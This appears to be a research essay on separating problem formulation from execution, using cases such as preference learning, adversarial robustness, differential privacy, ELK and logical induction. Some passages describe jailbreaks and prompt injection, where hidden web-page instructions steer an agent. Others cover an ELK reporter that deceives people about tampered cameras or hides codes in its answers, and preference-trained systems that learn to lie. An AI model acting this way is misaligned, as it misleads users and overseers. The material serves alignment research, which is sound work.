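*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with a person who watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The system has to produce behaviour the person prefers while asking for as few comparisons as possible. To measure success, the researchers used games and simulated robots that already had a reward function, hid that function from the system, and checked how much reward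 the system earned.

Their method learns a reward function from the comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

where R1 and R2 are the total rewards that the learned function gives to each clip. If the totals are equal, the chance is 50%. If clip 1 is one point ahead, it is 73%, and if it is three points ahead, 95%. This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, and chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the learned function until its predictions matched the human choices as closely as possible. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that even an enormous difference in reward never implies more than a 95% chance.

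The system practises to earn more of the predicted reward while people compare clips of its latest behaviour and the reward function updates to fit their answers. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, it used 5,500 comparisons with mixed results and never got past the first level of Qbert. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons that took under an hour of human time.

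Very little of the 2017 formulation was new. Christiano and colleagues say they follow the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to make it work with large neural networks and much more complex behaviour. That depended on details the researchers could only find by experiment. For example, when they collected all the comparisons at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The comparisons had to continue throughout training because the system kept reaching situations the early clips had not covered.

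Later researchers kept the basic statement of the problem but changed much of the rest. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations, which gave the system a head start and supplied extra comparisons, on the assumption that people would always prefer the human's performance to the system's. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes this work and notes that choosing the most informative clips to show people was still an important research challenge. In 2022, OpenAI used the approach to train language models to follow written instructions, with people comparing answers instead of clips. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the Bradley-Terry formula so that developers could train a language model directly on comparisons, without first fitting a separate reward function.

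By 2026, a small experimental method had become part of how companies train their chat models. Wen and colleagues, for example, used comparison data from Anthropic's production training to test one of their agents' ideas at full scale. But one of the original assumptions is still doubtful. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, warns that a model of human choice may get people's preferences wrong if it ignores their irrationality and systematic biases.

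This history supports the idea that execution is the hard part less than chess does. People had the basic statement by 2012, and five years later a small team had it working on fairly complex tasks. Refining it has taken longer, but not nearly as long as the 47 years chess took. The history does show how much can depend on the statement. The researchers replaced "what people want" with "what people choose after seeing a short clip", and every system trained this way inherits the difference between the two. In Christiano's example of the broken vase, people would choose the cleaner that lies.

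### A decade of small changes to pictures

An attacker can often make an image classifier mistake a cat for guacamole by changing the photograph so slightly that people hardly notice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this gap between people and machines "astonishingly large". Such changes can reduce a classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing, even when it is more accurate than people on ordinary images.

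Researchers turned this into a precise problem by limiting how far the attacker can change each pixel. A computer stores each pixel's colours as numbers from 0 to 255. Under the most common limit, written 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower each number by up to 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A classifier f is robust on an image x with the correct label y if

f(x + d) = y for every change d whose largest entry is at most 8/255

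The size of the largest entry is a norm, so researchers call the problem norm-bounded. They score a classifier by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit.

Without a limit on how much each pixel can change, an attacker could replace the picture of a cat with one of a dog and claim success when the classifier labeled it "dog". A small change almost always leaves the subject of the picture, and therefore the correct answer, unchanged.

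The problem passes the test of unlimited computing power, since a large enough computer could check a classifier by trying every permitted change. No real computer can do this, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and 17 options for each give about 10^3,780 versions of a single picture. Researchers therefore attack the classifier with the best methods they have and count how often it still answers correctly. This can only overestimate robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where theirs failed. For some defences, researchers can prove that no permitted change alters an answer, which gives a lower limit on robust accuracy.

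Progress has been real but slow on the usual test, CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. In 2017, Madry and colleagues trained a network on attacked images and reported about 46% accuracy under attack. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74%, while the best classifiers label nearly all of the unaltered photographs correctly. Bartoldson's group also estimated that human accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%, because some permitted changes alter what a picture shows. The problem statement that had guided the field for years was therefore slightly wrong, and researchers learned how much this mattered only after they had made much progress on the problem.

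Rando and colleagues treat this record as a warning. The goal was clear, the models were fairly simple and the score was easy to understand, yet after a decade the problem was still largely unsolved. They blame some of the delay on weak testing, since many researchers did not attack their own defences hard enough. The problems that replaced it are worse in almost every respect. A jailbreak, for instance, is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". To check whether a jailbreak had worked, early studies searched the model's answer for certain phrases. Later ones asked another language model to judge, but a defence that filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses. The attacker also has no natural limits. If any prompt counts, so does asking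 the model to repeat a harmful passage that the prompt already contains, which reveals nothing new.

Two of their other examples help separate the effect of a clear statement from the difficulty of the problem. Machine unlearning originally meant making a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a given training example, and researchers found exact solutions. They then began trying to remove whole topics, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Nobody can say exactly where such a topic ends, and the exact solutions no longer apply. The lack of a clear statement seems to be a large part of the trouble here.

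Prompt injection suggests that much of the work can remain after a problem is clearly stated. An attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. It is often easy to check whether an attack succeeded, for example by seeing whether the agent sent an email the attacker asked for. Defence is still difficult, because the instructions can take almost any form and can build up over several steps.

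Rando and colleagues also report that some critics think the field is finally working on the right problems. These critics say everyone knew that the limit on pixel changes was a simplification, since a real attacker can rotate the image or put a sticker on the object, and that robustness to small changes is necessary for security but far from sufficient. Others say that newer language models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true for typical attacks, but say that the worst case has barely improved. They think demonstrating attacks on vaguely defined problems is useful when the danger is clear and immediate. But they say researchers who want to understand the subject should choose narrow, formal problems, because if they can't make progress on those, they have little hope with the broader ones.

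That last step is not certain, because a formal problem can be harder than the practical one it stands for. The formal problem requires safety against every possible attack, while a company may get much of what it needs from several imperfect filters. Still, this is the best of the three histories as evidence that execution can be hard, because researchers had an exact goal and a public score, and got only part of the way after a decade of effort.

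People who think formulation is most of the work could answer that the slow progress proves their point, because small changes to pixels were the wrong question. They may be right about the question, but if they give this answer whenever a well-stated problem turns out to be hard, no research history could be evidence against their view. The answer also shifts from how hard the work is to how much it matters. A perfect score on CIFAR-10 would be a remarkable achievement but would protect few real systems. The choice of problem therefore did more than any later step to determine the work's value, but that doesn't mean the later steps were easy.

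### Problems chosen after the fact

Anyone can choose historical cases to suit an argument. Soares picked Cantor and Maxwell, whose formulations succeeded. Chess and adversarial examples are famous partly because they went unsolved for so long, whereas people seldom write histories of problems that were solved soon after they were stated. A collection of famous problems will therefore make execution look harder than it usually is.

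One partial remedy is to look at problems that someone grouped together before knowing how they would turn out. Shannon mentions two others that are as precise as chess. The first is Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 3, 5 and 6, for example, are 011, 101 and 110, so each column contains two ones and the player to move loses. People had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly. The second is the chess ending with a king and rook against a lone king, which a short set of rules is enough to win. In 1914, Torres y Quevedo built a machine that always won it. These are only three examples, but their statements are equally clear, and the remaining work ranged from applying a simple rule to nearly half a century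 of research, so we can infer very little from a precise statement about how hard the rest will be.

Shannon also listed eight kinds of machine that seemed possible "in the immediate future", including ones that could translate between languages, route telephone calls and orchestrate a melody. This is a fairer sample than a list of later successes, because Shannon wrote it in advance. Translation took far longer than Shannon expected, and it never became a sharply defined problem like chess, because people still disagree about what makes a translation good. Machines now translate well even so, after learning from enormous numbers of examples. Translation therefore fits neither view neatly, since the work after 1950 was long and difficult, but researchers did it without ever settling exactly what they were trying to achieve.

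## Whether stating a problem can be separated from solving it

Someone planning to automate alignment research may not need to know whether formulation or execution is harder. If people can give a machine a written task statement and get back a solution, the machine saves them the execution, however large a share of the work that is. OpenAI's "automated research intern" fits this division of labour, and Africa's categories also separate formalisation from technical execution.

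A task statement is also reusable. Suppose, for illustration, that stating a problem takes ten weeks and one serious attempt at solving it takes two. Formulation is then 83% of the work if one team makes a single attempt, but 9% (ten weeks out of 110) if fifty teams each make one. Agents can make far more attempts than people, so a problem could be worth stating even if doing so takes a very long time.

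In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, discussed the allegation that the "real" problem solving happens while people give a problem its structure. He and Allen Newell had replied that, if this were true, someone given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem. Chess puzzles support their reply, because the later puzzles in a book are still hard even though the rules never change. Simon nevertheless saw merit in the milder claim that people put much of their effort into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

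### A definition that other people could build on

Differential privacy is a good example of a definition that let many other researchers make progress. A hospital might want to publish how many of its patients smoke without revealing whether any particular patient does. Researchers had long tried adding random noise to such statistics, but they disagreed about what the noise had to achieve.

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, compared two databases that differ in one person's record. If every possible answer is almost equally likely from both, then the answer reveals almost nothing about that person. For any two such databases x and x′, and any answer t, they required that

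| ln( P(t from x) / P(t from x′) ) | ≤ ε

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much an answer may reveal, and they treated its size as a policy choice. With ε = 0.1, no answer can be more than e^0.1 (about 1.105) times as likely from one database as from the other.

The hospital meets this requirement for a simple count by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution, in which the chance of a number y is proportional to exp(−ε|y|). Suppose 412 patients smoke and ε is 0.1. The average error is then 10, and about one answer in twenty is off by more than 30. If the hospital publishes 420, the noise was 8. If one of the smokers had been a non-smoker, the true count would have been 411, and publishing 420 would have required noise of 9, which is less likely than 8 by a factor of 1.105. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the factor is never larger than this, whatever the hospital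 publishes, and this completes the proof.

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other patient's record. If the attacker initially thinks the remaining patient is equally likely to smoke or not, the published answer can make them at most 52.5% sure either way.

Once the definition was fixed, the remaining questions were mathematical. Dwork and colleagues extended the method from counts to other calculations by measuring sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the true answer, and scaling the noise to match. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of patients in each age group. Changing one person's age can lower one group's count by 1 and raise another's by 1, so the sensitivity is 2, however many groups there are. Earlier methods needed more noise as the number of groups grew. Dwork and colleagues also showed how each question in a series uses up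 part of a fixed total ε.

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, then adjusted the amount of noise to the particular database as well as to the question. One record can move a median a long way in the worst case, but it hardly moves it in most real databases, so much less noise is usually enough. But the amount of noise now depends on private records and could itself reveal information about them. They prevented this by making the amount change only gradually from one database to the next.

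Researchers have since loosened the definition for some purposes, for instance by letting the guarantee fail with a tiny probability, but they kept the comparison between two databases that differ in one record. Neither they nor the US Census Bureau, which used a version of the definition for the 2020 census, had to start by working out what privacy is.

Before 2006, researchers proposed definitions of privacy that turned out to be flawed. Dwork and colleagues describe one that measured privacy by the amount of noise. Other researchers then pointed out how much an attacker could infer from knowing the general pattern of the data. Definitions based on averages also failed, because they allowed rare but serious breaches. Suppose a hospital with n patients picks one at random and publishes that person's full record. By a standard statistical measure, changing one record changes the distribution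 of possible outputs by only 1/n, yet every output exposes somebody. The 2006 definition rules this out, because changing a record makes one of the outputs impossible, so the ratio of that output's probabilities with and without the change is infinite.

Researchers also had to learn what was achievable. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had shown that if a database answers enough questions too accurately, an attacker can reconstruct almost all of it. Cryptographers usually demand that leakage be negligible, but Dwork and colleagues showed that no useful statistic could meet that standard. They chose a strict definition partly because meeting it required little sacrifice, which they knew only because they already had a method that met it. Differential privacy is therefore good evidence that people can separate stating a problem from solving it once they have the right definition, but researchers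 found that definition partly by trying to solve the problem with worse ones.

### Ought's tasks for alignment research

In spring 2022, Ought, a non-profit developing an AI research assistant called Elicit, tried to list what AI might do for alignment researchers. Its *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* offered $200 to $2,000 for each task accepted into a public collection. People disagreed about whether AI could help substantially with alignment. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano thought automating the research was very important, while Eliezer Yudkowsky thought any AI able to do it would already be dangerous. Ought suspected they might have different tasks in mind.

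Each entry had to describe the researcher's situation, what the AI would receive and what it should return, and include 2 to 20 worked examples. Ought's suggestions ranged from summarising papers to outlining a theory for "a fuzzy, underspecified domain". Entries did not need a rule for scoring answers. An AI would succeed if its output was roughly as good as the examples, so somebody still had to compare them.

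Ought warned that tasks written in isolation would probably be less suited to automation, and that people should ideally develop the tasks and the automation together. It therefore planned to treat an AI's failure on tasks written in isolation as only weak evidence that AI could not help.

One contributor found it hard to define a task for an AI without trying the task first. The proposed AI would take a concept and list the background knowledge a reader needs to understand it. After three or four attempts to produce good answers by hand, the contributor found that the right list depended on the paper in which the concept appeared, so the task's input needed to include the paper too. It was also unclear how broad the listed concepts should be. The contributor called the problem much harder than expected and planned to try simpler examples.

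The organisers planned to publish the collection and use it to guide Elicit. Elicit became a separate company in 2023 and is best known for finding and summarising research papers, which was among the more routine items on Ought's list. The collection did not become a standard test for research agents; Wen and colleagues, for example, built their experiment around a single problem with an automatic score. This suggests that a list of tasks is of limited use until someone also works out how to judge the answers. It does not prove that the tasks were badly written, since the language models of 2022 could do little with them.

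### Problems that change as people work on them

Simon's paper also contains an argument against a clean separation. A well-structured problem should have a definite test for solutions that a machine can apply. The solver should also be able to represent every possible state, every move and all the relevant knowledge from the start, using a practicable amount of computation. Simon argued that almost no interesting problem meets these conditions, and that chess does not. A chess program that relies on approximate scores, as Shannon proposed, has to revise its analysis whenever the opponent makes an unexpected move. Over a whole game, this means "continually redefining what the problem is".

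Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client supplies a few requirements, such as the number of rooms and a budget. The architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, then divides the structure further until the heating system is a separate task with a precise goal, such as keeping the house at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside. Simon concluded that such problems are well structured in the small but ill structured in the large. The architect always has a fairly clear task at hand, but no one could have listed all the tasks at the beginning, and solving one may spoil the solution to another.

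The Royal Navy designed battleships in a similar way. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's account from the 1920s, in which senior officers set out the speed, armour and guns they wanted, and some fourteen departments then worked out the details. Each department had a reasonably clear task, but towards the end they discovered that their requirements overlapped and that the ship could not have the best of everything, so they met to agree on compromises. Murray called this the most difficult and interesting stage. Dividing alignment into a list of precise tasks may lead to the same difficulty, because the agents could complete every item and still leave people to fit the results together.

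But some changes to a problem are compatible with the separation view. One example is the problem of covering a chessboard that has two opposite corners removed, leaving 62 squares, with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. A solver could try arrangements for a very long time, but would finish much sooner by noticing that the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and each domino covers one of each, so no arrangement works. The solver has found a better way to describe the problem, but the test for a correct answer still applies. This kind of restatement is part of execution, and the person who hands over the problem need not be involved. The house is different because what the client will accept may change once they see a design.

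Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, thought that most problems of public policy were like this. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, published in the same year as Simon's paper, they called such problems wicked and contrasted them with tame ones, such as finding checkmate in five moves. They wrote that "the formulation of a wicked problem is the problem!" and gave poverty as an example. If poverty means low income, a planner has to ask what causes low income. The cause might be a weak economy or a lack of skills, and the lack of skills might come from problems with schools, people's health or something else. Each explanation is also a proposal about what to change. A planner therefore cannot gather all the relevant information before thinking about solutions, because what is relevant depends on the solution.

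Rittel and Webber wrote that wicked problems have no point at which the work is clearly finished, and that people judge solutions as good or bad rather than true or false. Some of alignment fits this description, especially the question of whose intentions an AI should follow when people disagree, but much of it fits less well. Rittel and Webber stressed that planners cannot experiment freely, because a motorway, once built, changes the lives of everyone near it. Alignment researchers can train a small model, see what goes wrong, delete it and try again. They can start with a poor statement of the problem as long as they find out it is poor before anyone relies on the result.

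### How a proof changed the meaning of "polyhedron"

Mathematics ought to be the easiest place to separate stating from solving, since a theorem is either proved or not. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that even mathematicians often learn what they are trying to prove by trying to prove it. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, tells the story as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, with the actual history in the footnotes. The class is discussing a formula that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750. If a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, has V corners, E edges and F faces, then

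V − E + F = 2

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. If the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber, we can cut out one face and stretch the rest flat, so that V − E + F should now be 1. We then draw diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Next, we remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, which also leaves the total unchanged. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 1.

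The pupils respond with shapes for which the formula fails, and one of them, Delta, defends it by changing the definition:

| Shape | V − E + F | How Delta excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside | 4 | A polyhedron is a single surface, and this is two |
| Two tetrahedra joined only along an edge or at a corner | 3 | Exactly two faces must meet at each edge, and the faces must connect without passing through a corner |
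| A star-shaped solid that Lakatos calls the urchin | −6 | The edges of a face may not cross each other |
| A picture frame | 0 | Delta gives up and loses interest in such "monsters" |

Another pupil suggests mockingly that Delta should define a polyhedron as anything for which the formula holds. Nothing would then be left to prove.

The picture frame is the most useful of these shapes, because it fails at a particular step of the proof. A rubber picture frame with one face cut out still cannot lie flat, because of the hole through the middle. The proof relied on the unstated condition that the surface could stretch onto a plane after losing one face. With that condition included, the theorem covers a definite class of shapes. Mathematicians also found a more general formula for surfaces with holes, in which every hole lowers the total by 2, so 0 is the right answer for a frame. The Stanford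 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* states the general claim that concepts often start out vague or ambiguous and become sharper during a long debate, while mathematicians refine the proofs along with them.

Later, Lakatos has another pupil defend Delta. The pupil argues that the early geometers had only ordinary solids in mind, for which the formula was true and the proof sound, and that the critics stretched the word "polyhedron" to cover things nobody had meant. Lakatos admits in a footnote that this is not quite accurate history either, because Johannes Kepler had described star-shaped solids long before Euler. The classroom dialogue shows how trying to prove something can change the question, but because it tidies up the history, it is weak evidence of how often this happens. In *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), the philosopher of mathematics David Corfield agrees that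 the revised concept, which covers solids one could deform into a sphere, was worth distinguishing. But he doubts that proofs and counterexamples usually drive such changes.

Nobody could have written the corrected theorem in 1750, and revising the statement fell to whoever had understood why the proof failed. Defenders of separation can still cite the end of this history, since someone given the corrected theorem today can prove it without knowing anything about urchins.

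### Nine designers and a litter bin

In *Creativity in the design process* (2001), Dorst and Cross observed designers at work rather than reconstructing the past as Lakatos did. They gave nine industrial designers, each with 5 to 20 years of experience, two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. The designers thought aloud while two cameras recorded them. When they asked for information about materials, costs or passengers, an experimenter handed them a prepared sheet on that topic. Five design teachers then scored redrawn versions of the nine designs for creativity, ergonomics and other qualities, and gave each a separate overall score out of 10.

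All nine designers interpreted the assignment differently, and they kept changing their interpretations. After 26 minutes, one proposed replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. The designer was shocked to learn that the train's toilets already emptied onto the rails, and decided to change that as well. The designer began to sketch a container that would suck in and compress litter, and asked to discuss the new interpretation with the railway company. The judges gave this design the highest score for creativity, 7.6, and the second-highest overall, 6.6. The designer with the best overall score, 7.0, first widened the task from a bin to a whole litter system, then narrowed it by keeping the existing way of emptying the bins, and later dropped an idea about building the bin into a seat because time was short.

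Dorst and Cross concluded that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, rather than defining the problem first. They find some structure in the problem, use it to sketch part of a solution, see the problem differently as a result, and continue until the two fit. Researchers call this co-evolution. Ball and Christensen (2019), in *Advancing an Understanding of Design Cognition and Design Metacognition*, reviewed the field and found good evidence for it. In the design teams studied in *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, it also happened regularly, often because the team leader started it. But according to *The Evolution of "Co-evolution" (Part I)*, researchers use the word for several different ideas and had never examined it critically.

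The experiment shows that good designers revise their brief, but not that they have to. Dorst and Cross had no comparison group who worked to a fixed brief, and they deliberately wrote an open one that required balancing many concerns. Another of their observations points the other way. Newspapers made up 40% of the litter, and this fact and a few related ones were scattered across the information sheets. All nine designers combined these facts into the idea of collecting newspapers separately and thought the idea was original, as had all 21 students who did the same assignment in earlier research. Whoever prepared the sheets had unintentionally done much of the work of finding that solution.

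### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an alignment problem that tests both views. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, considered it a central open problem. In the main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. But some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed a diamond after a thief had taken it. The predictor might in some sense "know" about the theft, because it needs that information to make its forecasts. The problem, known as ELK, is to train a reporter that uses this knowledge to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

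The obvious approach is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer correctly. This could produce an honest reporter, which translates what the predictor knows into human terms, or one that says what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both would give the same answers throughout training and differ only when the cameras mislead people, which is when the answer matters. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that this training does not favor telling the truth over telling people what they would believe.

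ARC worked on the problem as a kind of game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a situation in which it could still produce the dishonest reporter. For example, the first player might propose penalising complicated reporters, hoping that translating is simpler than imitating a person. The second player replies that a very advanced predictor may represent the world so differently from people that translating is more complicated. The first player then has to improve the method or try another.

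One of the examples in Ought's prize shows the same pattern. The proposal is to reward the reporter for answers that help readers learn about the world. The reply is that people don't know, for example, whether the dark side of the moon is hotter than usual right now, so a dishonest reporter could use its answer as a code for the activity of some part of the predictor. The answer would then be informative but not true.

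In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and was surprised by their number and quality. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Other groups also took up the problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, for example, treats it as the practical question of how to recover what trained models know when asking them directly may not be enough. To this extent the separation worked, since a few people wrote the problem down and many others were trying to solve it within two months.

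Other features of the contest fit the separation view less well. No machine could score the entries, because judging an entry meant inventing a situation in which it would fail, which took much the same skill as proposing a good method. Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches ARC had also considered. ARC had described its main contribution as a large number of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems difficult. The failed approaches were thus a large part of the problem statement. Without them, a newcomer would probably have thought that training on correct answers was enough.

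By late 2022, ARC had moved on to asking whether people could tell when a forecast had an unusual cause. If the predictor normally forecasts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, people might be able to notice when it does so because someone has tampered with the camera. This approach avoids having to translate everything the predictor knows, but it requires defining what it means for a network's output to have one cause or another. ARC spent much of the next few years on that problem, looking for a mathematical account of what explains a network's behaviour.

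In early 2025, it published a precise conjecture about one part of this. A random reversible circuit that turns 60 bits into 60 bits has 2^40 possible inputs that end in 20 zeros. Each has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we should expect about a million such outputs. If a circuit produced none, that would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something about its structure explained it. Roughly, the conjecture is that whenever this happens, for circuits of any size, there is a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the same program would reject every supposed explanation for 99% of random circuits.

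Later in 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a neural network's average output from its internal structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. In January 2026, it published a set of very small networks for testing such methods, each with between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers. The largest that its researchers believed they more or less understood had 32. In four years, ARC had moved from a question whose answers only experts could judge to one where a computer can measure the error of each answer. Nobody could have given contestants the new question in 2022, because ARC reached it by finding out what was wrong with a series of earlier ones. The new question is also far removed from the original problem of the diamond, since an accurate estimate would not by itself show whether a thief had been in the vault.

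### How long a statement lasts

These cases support a middle position. People can separate stating a problem from solving it within one round of work, but what they learn by trying to solve it changes what they should ask in the next round. This is close to Simon's distinction between problems in the small and problems in the large. The 2022 contestants and the researchers who built on differential privacy each had a fixed question, but the people who wrote those questions had usually revised them in response to failed solutions.

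However, we can't infer much from this position alone about how much people can hand over, because rounds vary so much in length. The core of the 2006 privacy definition has lasted for two decades, so most people who work on the subject can treat it as fixed. ARC pursued its original question for about a year before moving to a related one, and Dorst and Cross's designers changed their task several times in an afternoon. If alignment problems are mostly like privacy after 2006, people can state them and hand over the rest, but if they are like the designers' litter bin task, whoever states the problem has to stay involved while it is being solved.

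How long a round takes seems to depend mainly on whether something can satisfy the problem statement without being what people wanted. Checkmate has no such loopholes, and people have found few serious ones in the privacy definition, apart from disputes over how small ε should be. "What the predictor knows" had many. Researchers could therefore spend some time trying to cheat on their own statement of an alignment problem before handing it over, as ARC's second player did with proposed solutions. If they find a new way to cheat every day, the statement is not ready to give to thousands of agents.

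Faster execution also makes each round shorter. A research community that takes five years to exhaust a question has that long to think of a better one. If agents exhaust it in a week, people will have to restate the problem far more often, or accept that the agents spend most of their time on an exhausted question. People could let the agents make small revisions themselves, and Wen and colleagues' finding that agents did better with vague directions than with specific ideas somewhat supports this. But a revision that changes the test of success needs someone's approval, just as the designer with the hole in the floor wanted to consult the railway.

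People can still leave the solving to agents, read the results after each round and write a new problem statement, provided that the results contain what they need. A score measures how well a method did, but the pupils in Lakatos's classroom learned more from seeing where the proof failed. If agents return only their best score, people may never learn of the failed attempts that would have shown them a flaw in the question. Agents can record those attempts, but someone still has to understand them well enough to see what they imply, and people who no longer solve the problems themselves will get less practice at that.

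## How large the share of formulation is

If researchers have to restate a problem after every round of work, the time this takes limits how fast research can go. No study seems to have timed alignment researchers at work, so there is no measured figure for the share of time they spend on formulation. The available evidence comes from the histories of a few projects and from studies of neighbouring fields.

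### Probabilities for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), one of MIRI's best-known results, is a useful example because the person who led the work later wrote down what happened and when. The paper is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Before anyone calculates the 87,653rd digit of π, 10% seems a sensible probability that it is a 7, but the standard rules of probability don't allow it. If A implies B, they require B to be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a reasoner who follows the rules must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Ordinary probability theory therefore describes only reasoners who already know every consequence of what they know.

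The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. For decades researchers had neither a solution nor a way to recognise one. As Garrabrant and colleagues put it, "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Researchers instead listed properties a good reasoner should have, and the paper collects seventeen of them. For example, claims the reasoner rates at 30% should turn out true about 30% of the time, and the reasoner should expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

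Some of these properties conflict. One that sounds reasonable is that a reasoner should approach certainty about a general claim as it checks more cases and finds no exception. No computable method can do this and also become fully consistent in the long run. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a set of probabilities with many attractive properties, and other researchers then proved that no program could even approximate it.

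The successful criterion came from an old argument about betting. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that is sure to lose money, and philosophers had long used the idea to justify the rules of probability. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a requirement in mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the reasoner has not proved can win for certain. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the requirement. They treated each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The prices are acceptable if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

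Suppose shares in "this digit is a 7" keep selling for 50 cents, for one distant digit of π after another. A trader who sells one share each time collects 50 cents and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents. The total profit would grow without limit, so the price in an acceptable market has to fall to about 10 cents. Similarly, if shares in pairs of claims that cannot both be true keep selling for 80 cents each, a trader can sell each pair for $1.60 and never pay out more than $1 on it.

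Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm so that a computer can run it and traders cannot exploit it. These are only two of the seventeen requirements, but ten others followed from them. The algorithm works because for any trader there are prices at which that trader does not trade. It combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader cannot exploit them. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use.

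Scott Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* dates the first relevant ideas to June 2013. Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who had been working on the same problem independently, spent part of the next year on a proposal they eventually abandoned. In about August 2014, Garrabrant set a narrower goal called the Benford test. If the truth of a series of statements looks random to any fast program, an algorithm that passes the test should assign probabilities that settle on the frequency with which the statements are true. For example, it should learn to assign a probability of about 30% to the claim that some extremely large number begins with a 1.

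An ugly algorithm passed the test in March 2015. Garrabrant then noticed that its probability for any one statement might never converge. Demski's earlier method did converge, so the next goal was a single algorithm that both passed the test and converged. In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant realised that both properties would follow from a market that no gambler could exploit. That same day, Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor showed that such a market was possible. The group spent another six months refining the theory but barely had to improve the algorithm.

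On a simple count, finding the criterion took 32 of about 38 months, or 84%. But much of that time went into solving earlier problems that were already precise. One was the Benford test, which took about seven months to pass. Another was the combined goal, which dates from around May 2015 and which the trading criterion achieved. If we count only the months in which Garrabrant had neither of these goals, formulation took about 16 months, or 42%. Both counts are defensible, because the criterion was the answer to one question and also the statement of a better one.

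Calendar months are also a poor measure of effort. Garrabrant joined MIRI full time only in December 2015, and several people worked on the final six months, so the tidying up probably took a larger share of the hours than of the months. The history is better evidence about difficulty than about effort. Two people proved the central result within a day of having the criterion, after years without one. But they had already spent months on closely related algorithms and could reuse a technique from other work. A mathematician without that preparation might have needed much longer.

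MIRI's work on "tiling" was slower. The problem is how an agent can build a successor that keeps its goals and will itself build successors that keep them. An agent could check a successor by simulating it exactly, but only if the agent is larger, which rules out most of the interesting cases. The researchers therefore required the agent to approve a successor without predicting everything it would do. They next considered agents that rely on mathematical proof and ran into Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent set of axioms cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Such an agent therefore has no straightforward way to trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

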